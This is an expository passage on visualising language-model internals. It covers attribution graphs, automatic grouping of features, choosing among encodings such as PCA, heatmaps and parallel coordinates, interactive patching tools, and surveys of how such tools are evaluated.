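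Training the transcoder takes the most computation, because each model needs its own. Draye and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight high-end graphics processors. They report that their graphs have a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of 0.95. These scores include all active features, so they aren't comparable with the 30% for the five-box diagram.

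### Automatic grouping and labels

Lindsey and colleagues found that a trained reader can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes but needs one to two hours to understand the graph as a whole. Several teams have therefore tried to automate the grouping of nodes.

Birardi and Paulo use fixed rules to sort features into boxes. They record where each feature is most active on a few extra prompts about the same concepts. A feature that always peaks on "Texas" goes into a box for Texas, and one that peaks just before the word "capital" goes into a box for saying "capital". For the Dallas prompt, the rules put 458 of 1,182 features into eight boxes. The replacement score rose from 0.30 to 0.53 and the completeness from 0.70 to 0.83. Part of this gain is automatic, since more features carry more influence.

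Swapping features is a better test. Starting from a prompt about a city in another state, Birardi and Paulo suppressed that state's features, added those from the Dallas graph and checked whether the model now answered "Austin". This worked for 40 of 49 states with the automatic Dallas boxes and for 38 with the human ones. Random features never worked, and the most influential features, chosen without regard to meaning, worked for six states at most. The method did less well on some other subjects:

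| Question | Successful swaps | Random features |
|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 72.8% | 0.7% |
| Author of a character's book | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| Founder of a product's company | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 18.9% | 1.1% |

These are best-case figures, because the researchers tried seven combinations of boxes and searched for a suitable strength in each case.

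*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups Llama 3.1 8B's own MLP units. For each unit, it calculates how much each prompt token contributes to the unit and how much the unit contributes to each candidate output. Units with similar contribution profiles go into the same cluster. A language model then describes each cluster, and a second one predicts the profiles from the description. A description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real values. On eight clusters chosen by people, the expert's and the machine's descriptions scored about the same on inputs (0.78 and 0.77), and the machine's scored higher on outputs (0.81 against 0.65). The machine's score is the best of 20 attempts per cluster, which favours it.

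The clusters affect the output roughly as their labels suggest. In the Dallas example, switching off a cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised that of "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. The same method found clusters that affect the model's response to a prompt that tricked it into giving harmful medical advice 28% of the time. Suppressing a cluster that responds to the word "pills" raised that rate to 88%, so the cluster normally helps prevent such advice.

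But the groups are less distinct than the separate boxes make them look. With 64 clusters, the silhouette score was 0.19, close to the value for barely separated clusters. The researchers also set the number of clusters by hand.

The simplest approach is to have a language model sort features into groups using written descriptions of them. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, did this for about 5 cents per graph of up to 80 nodes and 61 cents for one of 585. They compared the results with 15 graphs annotated by people. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and had to pick out its member from ten features. It succeeded 67% of the time for human groups and 81% to 83% for automatic groups of similar size. This test favours the automatic method, which formed its groups from the same kind of description. When the model instead had to recognise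 texts that activate the group, it scored about 82% for both human and automatic groups.

The method produced a box for the intermediate step, such as Texas, on 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. It did worse on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to show the known structure. It also ignores the edges, layers and token positions, so it cannot distinguish two features with similar descriptions that play different roles in the calculation.

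Because each graph takes few resources to produce, researchers can search many of them for interesting ones. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia, had a language model select ten, and found two worth presenting. In one, the model being explained added "Fork" to a sentence about a highway that "begins to follow the North". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River".

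All these evaluations test whether groups make sense to a language model or whether changing them alters the output. None tests whether people draw correct conclusions from the finished diagram, so it is unclear whether readers notice what a diagram omits or how much they trust an arrow between two boxes.

### Larger models and other kinds of model

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, drew graphs for five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They asked whether a model has already selected the noun when it writes "an" before "accountant". The two smallest models always wrote "a", and only the largest wrote "an" reliably. In its graph, features for "accountant" led to features for saying "an".

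Removing the features for "accountant" made "an" less likely in cases the models had got right, and strengthening them made it more likely in cases they had got wrong. These tests couldn't show whether the features affect the output directly or through other features, so Hanna and Ameisen repeated them while preventing the change from spreading to other features. The effects were much weaker, so the features for "accountant" act partly through later features, as the graph shows.

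The same study shows that a finding about one model may not hold for others. Lindsey and colleagues had found that Haiku often selects a rhyming word before it begins a line of verse and then writes towards it. The Qwen models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned the rest of the line around it.

Models that process images need an extra step, because a feature active on part of a picture has no text to label it. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, added heatmaps of attention over the image to their graphs of Gemma 3 4B. Experts still identified and grouped the features by hand. The researchers ran all their interventions on the model with its MLP layers replaced, so these tests don't establish that the original model works the same way.

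*DifFRACT* (2026) extends the method to FLUX.1, which generates images from text. In all six comparisons, its transcoders matched or slightly exceeded the accuracy of sparse autoencoders with the same number of active features. The transcoders also allow tracing from one feature to another, which the autoencoders do not.

Attribution graphs can also be useful without a person reading them. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) computes a graph for each step of a model's written reasoning and looks for structural patterns that distinguish faulty steps from sound ones. This avoids grouping by hand, but the graph still depends on how well the transcoders imitate the model.

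## Choosing an encoding for a question

Each encoding preserves some relations in the data and loses others, so the best choice depends on the question. The last column of the table shows which facts about the six-input example each encoding revealed: that there are two groups, that h2 mirrors h1, or that h3 decides the output.

| Encoding | Data it takes | Keeps exactly | Distorts or hides | Hard to read beyond | Questions it answers | Six-input example |
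|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear projection (PCA) | Table | Straight lines and midpoints | Differences along directions it leaves out | Several thousand points | How do the items differ most, and in which variables? | Groups and, from the loadings, mirroring |
| Neighbour-preserving projection (t-SNE, UMAP) | Table or pairwise distances | Nothing | Long distances, gaps, density, extreme outliers | Several thousand points | Which items are most alike? | Groups, at suitable settings |
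| Similarity layout | Pairwise similarities | Nothing, unless the distances fit a plane | Distances that don't fit, and the reason two items are alike | Several thousand points, or about 100 with labels | Which inputs, units or models resemble each other? | Groups in a map of inputs, mirroring in a map of units |
| Heatmap | Table or pairwise similarities | Every value, as finely as the colours allow | Patterns, if the row order or colour scale is unsuitable | About 1,000 rows, or a few dozen with printed numbers | Where are the high values, and which columns match? | Groups, mirroring and rule, with separate column scales |
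| Parallel coordinates | Table | Every value of a single line | Relations between distant axes, and lines under other lines | About 8 axes and 100 lines | Which ranges of which variables go with a result? | Groups, mirroring and, with h3 next to the output, rule |
| Node-link diagram | Network | Which nodes have a link | Links below the cut-off, and exact weights | About 100 nodes, or a few hundred if links are sparse | What connects to what, and by which path? | Rule, in a drawing of the weights |
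| Attribution graph | Network of active features for one prompt | Direct effects in the replacement model, before pruning | Inactive features, the causes of attention, and pruned nodes | A few dozen nodes | Which features led to this output? | Rule for B's "yes", but nothing for A's "no" |

The size limits are rough estimates for still images on an ordinary screen. A scatterplot of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels fits 40,000 dots of 5 by 5 pixels only in an even grid, and real points bunch together. The limits for parallel coordinates and node-link diagrams are based loosely on the reader studies in earlier sections. Zooming and brushing can raise them.

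The heatmap worked well here partly because the example has only 24 activations. If the layer had 1,000 units, the reader would have to find h3 among 1,000 columns, whereas a projection takes up no more space when units are added.

### Five steps

1. State the question so that it could have a wrong answer. "What does this layer look like?" is too vague, but "Can a flat boundary in this layer separate cats from dogs?" is specific enough.
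2. Identify the shape of the data: a table, a set of pairwise similarities or a network. Converting one shape into another requires a choice, such as a distance measure or a cut-off, which the caption should state.
3. Decide which relation must survive. It could be an exact value, a distance, a nearest neighbour, the side of a boundary or a connection. Then look for an encoding that keeps it.
4. Check the size. If there is too much to draw, take a random sample, average or filter, and remember that each of these can remove the answer.
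5. Name a check that could refute the reading, ideally before looking at the picture. It should use the original data or the model itself.

People often skip the last step, which is testing the hypothesis. La Rosa, Blasilli and colleagues (2023), in *State of the Art of Visual Analytics for eXplainable Deep Learning*, reviewed more than 60 papers and called for more tools for testing hypotheses, in addition to those for exploring. They also wanted more what-if analysis, in which the user changes the input or the model's internals and sees what happens.

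### Three questions worked through

The first example is the question of whether a layer separates two classes. Suppose the layer has 1,000 units and there are 5,000 inputs, half from each class, so the data form a table with 5,000 rows and 1,000 columns. If "separates" means that a later layer could tell the classes apart with a flat boundary, the plot should preserve which side of the boundary each input is on. A heatmap would need 5 million cells, so a linear projection is the better choice.

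PCA may leave out the direction that matters, as it did with h3. A more direct method is to train a linear probe on half of the inputs and plot the other half, with the probe's direction as the vertical axis. The horizontal axis can be the direction of greatest variance at right angles to it. For the six-input example, a plot with h3 as the vertical axis would have the "yes" inputs in one row and the "no" inputs in another, with the two groups on the left and right. If the probe's accuracy on the plotted half is near 50%, the layer doesn't separate the classes linearly.

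When the question is which training settings matter, the data are a table with one row per training run. For five settings and 60 runs, parallel coordinates with brushing are a good start. But some settings may matter only in combination. For example, accuracy might be 90% when the learning rate and the batch size (how many examples the model processes per training step) are both low or both high, and 80% otherwise. Each value of each setting then averages 85%, so neither setting seems to matter on its own. A two-by-two heatmap of accuracy shows the pattern clearly. Parallel coordinates show it only if the two axes are next to each other, in which case the lines for the good runs are flat and those for the bad runs cross.

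Analysts can check the best combinations by training them again with new random starting weights. If repeats of the same combination differ by two percentage points, a one-point lead is weak evidence that one combination is better than another.

The third question is why the model gave a particular answer. A heatmap over the text is enough to show which input words mattered, and it can be checked by removing those words. The internal steps that led to the answer form a network, and the diagram needs to preserve the direct effect of one feature on another. An attribution graph does this for a short prompt. It can be checked by predicting what will happen when a feature changes, and then changing it.

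For input B in the six-input example, setting h3 to 0 should change the answer to "no", while changing h1 should not affect the answer. Input A's graph is empty, but comparing A with B helps because copying B's h3 into A changes A's answer to "yes".

### A view of the model's internals for non-experts

Activation patching, which means copying an activation from one input to another, usually requires programming. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) lets users do it by dragging with a mouse. The project began with a workshop in which 13 philosophy graduate students, ten of them barely familiar with heatmaps, used an ordinary layer-by-token grid. Most found something interesting in their own prompts, but several wanted a way to test whether the model used what the grid showed.

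PatchLens displays a prompt as a grid, with a row for each token and a column for each layer. Arrows show how information can move between cells. Clicking a cell lists the ten tokens its activation most resembles and dims the cells that could not have influenced it. Dragging a cell onto the grid of a second prompt copies its activation there and runs the model again.

In one example, researchers prompted Meta's Llama 3.1 70B for the cities of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. They copied the activation for "Tower" at layer 20 to the last part of "Colosseum", and the answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". The copied activation was enough to change the answer to this prompt, but the model may also store the information elsewhere, and layer 20 may not matter for other prompts.

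Lincroft and colleagues then compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, an interactive diagram of how a transformer works, in a study of 61 people without a background in AI. On a 13-point knowledge test, PatchLens users averaged 7.4 and Transformer Explainer users averaged 8.7. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.8 points worse to 0.3 points better for PatchLens, so people may learn less from PatchLens and are unlikely to learn much more. PatchLens users rated their own understanding about as highly as the other group did, despite their lower average score.

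PatchLens users reported slightly less mental effort, and 21 of 32 wrote a prompt from scratch, compared with 1 of 29 in the other group. Part of that difference may come from the PatchLens tutorial, which suggested that users try their own prompts. The test covered general knowledge about models, such as the fact that they produce text one token at a time. It did not measure whether people could explain a particular answer, which is the main purpose of patching.

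### Linked views and animated change

With brushing and linking, a reader can combine encodings that preserve different relations. Suppose a PCA plot of the six-input example is next to a parallel coordinates plot. Selecting "yes" on the output axis highlights B, D and F in the PCA plot, where they are spread over both groups. The linked plots show more directly than either view alone that the groups do not match the answers.

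Readers still have to move their attention between two different kinds of picture. An animation can reduce this effort by turning one picture into the other. *Animated Transition between Node-Link and Parallel Coordinates Visualizations* (Salako, Hagen and Tominski, 2025) presents an animation with three phases. First, the links fade out and two parallel axes fade in. Then each dot moves and stretches into a line between its values on the two axes. Finally, labels and other details appear. The researchers suggest that further axes could then unfold like an accordion.

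In the basic version of the animation, the dots change shape, size and position at once, in two seconds. In the staged version, each dot becomes a short line, moves into place, and then grows to full length. Each stage takes two seconds, with small delays between dots.

Seven doctoral students tried to follow one node of a 77-node network through each animation and rated how well they could do this from 0 to 5. Where the lines were dense, the basic version scored 2.2 and the staged version 4.4. For isolated lines, the scores were 4.4 and 5.0. The students found the basic version smoother and its length more suitable. They thought the stages helped but the small delays did not.

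These are the opinions of a very small group, and the researchers did not measure errors or time. The students also followed only one item at a time. For a group of items, brushing is probably safer, because the highlighting stays visible and the reader can recheck it. The animation also removes the links before the attribute values appear, so the reader has to remember which nodes were connected.

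### When a second view catches an error

A second view can expose an error in the first only if it keeps information the first lost. A heatmap of distances can show that the clusters in a t-SNE plot are weak, as it did for the altered blood-cell data. A scatterplot can show that two rows of a heatmap are unrelated even though their colours look similar.

Two views can also contain the same error. If someone reduces the six-input example to two principal components and plots these with t-SNE, a heatmap and parallel coordinates, all three plots will show the same groups and none will show the role of h3. Wrong class labels also give every view the wrong colours. A distance heatmap and a similarity layout share any fault in the distance table, and an attribution graph and its simplified diagram share any fault in the transcoder. Brushing can make such agreement look more convincing than it is.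 Before treating a second view as a check, it helps to ask whether it would look different if the first reading were wrong.

Software can help choose the second view. Nuthalapati, Hinds and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing XAI Interpretation through a Reverse Mapping from Insights to Visualizations*, built a system that starts from what a reader believes a chart shows. The reader types a claim about attributions, and a language model classifies it as one of three types:

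- reading a value, such as the average attribution of blood pressure
- a correlation, such as attributions for age rising with age
- a comparison between variables

The system then restates the claim precisely and prompts the reader to fill in anything missing. It highlights the relevant parts of the chart and, if the chart doesn't suit the claim, adds another. It chooses the new chart based on published design guidelines, for example a scatterplot for a correlation.

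In one demonstration, a reader of a heatmap claimed that the attributions for blood pressure and blood fats were unrelated. The system drew a scatterplot of the two, which showed no pattern and so supported the claim. In another, a reader of a scatterplot claimed that blood pressure raised the predicted progression of diabetes in most patients. The system drew each patient as a dot and separated the dots by whether the attribution was positive or negative. More were negative, so the claim was wrong. Counting the patients in each group would have shown this without a second chart.

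In a small online study with 25 people, 84% called the additions very helpful. When participants had missed an error in a claim using the original chart, they found it 56% of the time after seeing the additions. This is encouraging, but the study had no comparison group that looked at the original chart a second time, so some of the improvement may come from reconsidering the claim. One person interviewed separately received a heatmap and could not see how it related to the claim.

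### Generated text beside the chart

Explaining a chart in words can also help readers. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven explanation charts, including a saliency overlay and several attribution plots. Each person saw all seven charts both with and without a text by GPT-5.6 Sol, with the two conditions in random order. The text explained how to read the chart and what it meant in that case.

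After each chart, participants rated their understanding of the model and their trust in its prediction on five-point scales. With the text, average understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96 and trust from 3.76 to 4.01. People who seldom used explanation tools gained the most. An earlier test with 63 people, using texts written by GPT-4o, had similar results.

The study measured how well people thought they understood but didn't test whether they were right. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that plausible text could create an illusion of understanding, and recommend testing comprehension and the ability to detect errors.

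The language model also had instructions to include relevant improvements in accuracy in its explanations, so the text beside a heatmap of a faulty circuit board mentioned that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. Ratings of understanding rose more for this chart than for any other. In the experiment on scatterplots and trust by Doppalapudi and colleagues, even invented accuracy figures made people trust a model more, so such figures may also explain some of the increase in trust here.

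Text generated from a chart also inherits the chart's errors. If a saliency map highlights the wrong part of an image, an accurate description of the map will repeat the mistake. A fairer test would include some misleading charts and measure whether the text makes people more or less likely to notice the errors.

### What researchers build and how they test it

*Visualization for Trust in Machine Learning Revisited* (Chatzimparmpas, Kucher and Kerren, 2023) classifies 542 published visual techniques for machine learning, the largest such count and up from 200 in their 2020 survey. A technique can use several kinds of picture, so the shares for each kind add up to more than 100%.

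| Kind of picture | Techniques | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scatterplots and projections | 294 | 54% |
| Bar charts | 243 | 45% |
| Tables and lists | 201 | 37% |
| Similarity layouts | 190 | 35% |
| Histograms | 174 | 32% |
| Matrices | 153 | 28% |
| Heatmaps | 149 | 27% |
| Node-link diagrams | 128 | 24% |
| Parallel coordinates | 73 | 13% |

The share of similarity layouts rose by 21 percentage points after 2020, more than that of any other kind of picture. In this survey, the category overlaps heavily with scatterplots because most similarity layouts are drawn as points. Most techniques (73%) link one view to another, and almost all use colour.

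The counts cover published research, mainly from visualisation conferences and journals, not everyday use. They also predate most work on attribution graphs. Plain bar charts and tables are more common than most of the specialised encodings, which is sensible because position and length suit a list of attributions well.

User evaluation is becoming more common but is still limited. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues found that 196 of the 542 techniques, or 36%, had no evaluation with users, compared with 51% in the 2020 survey. If the new total includes all of the original 200, only about 27% of the additions lacked one. Some techniques without a user evaluation may have had numerical tests instead, which are common for projection methods. Only 27 techniques, or 5%, had an evaluation that compared them with an alternative. A study without such a comparison can show that people like a visualization,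 but not that it works better than a table.

For *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, Subramonyam and Hullman spent two to three hours reading each of 52 papers on interactive tools meant to help people improve models, to assess the quality of the evidence. About half the papers described a change that someone made to a model or its data after using the tool, but only 15 described a change made by an expert user. Only 19 reported the effect of a change, usually on accuracy, so more than 60% gave no concrete evidence that the tool had improved anything. The review included only papers with some form of evaluation, so the share may be higher in the field as a whole.

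The tests were also easier than real work. Many papers used familiar datasets such as ImageNet and MNIST, for which experts already know what to expect. Researchers often designed a tool with a few experts and then asked the same experts to judge it. In three papers, the authors themselves were the experts consulted about the design. Sixteen papers used t-SNE and twelve used other methods of reducing dimensions, so any distortion from these methods could affect the conclusions. Subramonyam and Hullman recommend that papers state which users, data and models their claims apply to.

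### Do channel rankings still help?

Reda and colleagues doubt that rankings of visual channels can predict how people read a whole chart, and they argue that more ranking experiments will not help. Readers seldom convert each mark back into the number it represents. They usually look for a pattern in the whole image, and that pattern depends on the data and small design details as well as the channels.

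Their main example is the rainbow colour scale, which experts have long advised against because hues have no natural order. In one experiment, people saw four coloured maps and had to find the one whose data came from a different source. They did best with a rainbow scale and worst with shades of blue. The hues divide the smooth data into bands, which help people compare the overall distributions. In a later experiment with the same task, the rainbow scale again worked best when the odd map differed in its overall distribution, but the single-hue scale worked better when that map differed only in a small local shape. The channel and the task were the same in both cases, so no fixed ranking could have predicted both results.

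Reda and colleagues propose testing charts with computer models of early human vision. Their model reduces an image to about 1,000 statistics, such as how strongly edges point in each direction at each scale. They trained a simple classifier to identify from these statistics which of two scatterplots had the higher correlation. To be right 75% of the time, the classifier needed a difference of about 0.1 at a correlation of 0.4, and a smaller difference at higher correlations. Both results closely match data from human participants, although the classifier was not trained on any human judgments.

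This is a promising result for one task and one type of chart. The classifier must be retrained for each new combination of chart and task, and the vision model does not account for memory, attention or reasoning. Designers therefore cannot yet use the method to decide whether to draw a model as a heatmap or an attribution graph. The researchers accept that it will not replace all user studies.

The rankings are still useful for the task they are based on, reading and comparing single values. Even Reda and colleagues agree that people read exact amounts poorly from hue. Bars are still better than coloured cells for showing which of two attributions is larger.

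When the pattern as a whole matters, a designer can test the actual chart with a version of the four-map task. The designer draws one scatterplot coloured by the real classes and three with the class labels shuffled, then asks colleagues who haven't seen the data to pick the odd one out. A guess is right 25% of the time, so three people guessing independently would all be right about 1.6% of the time.
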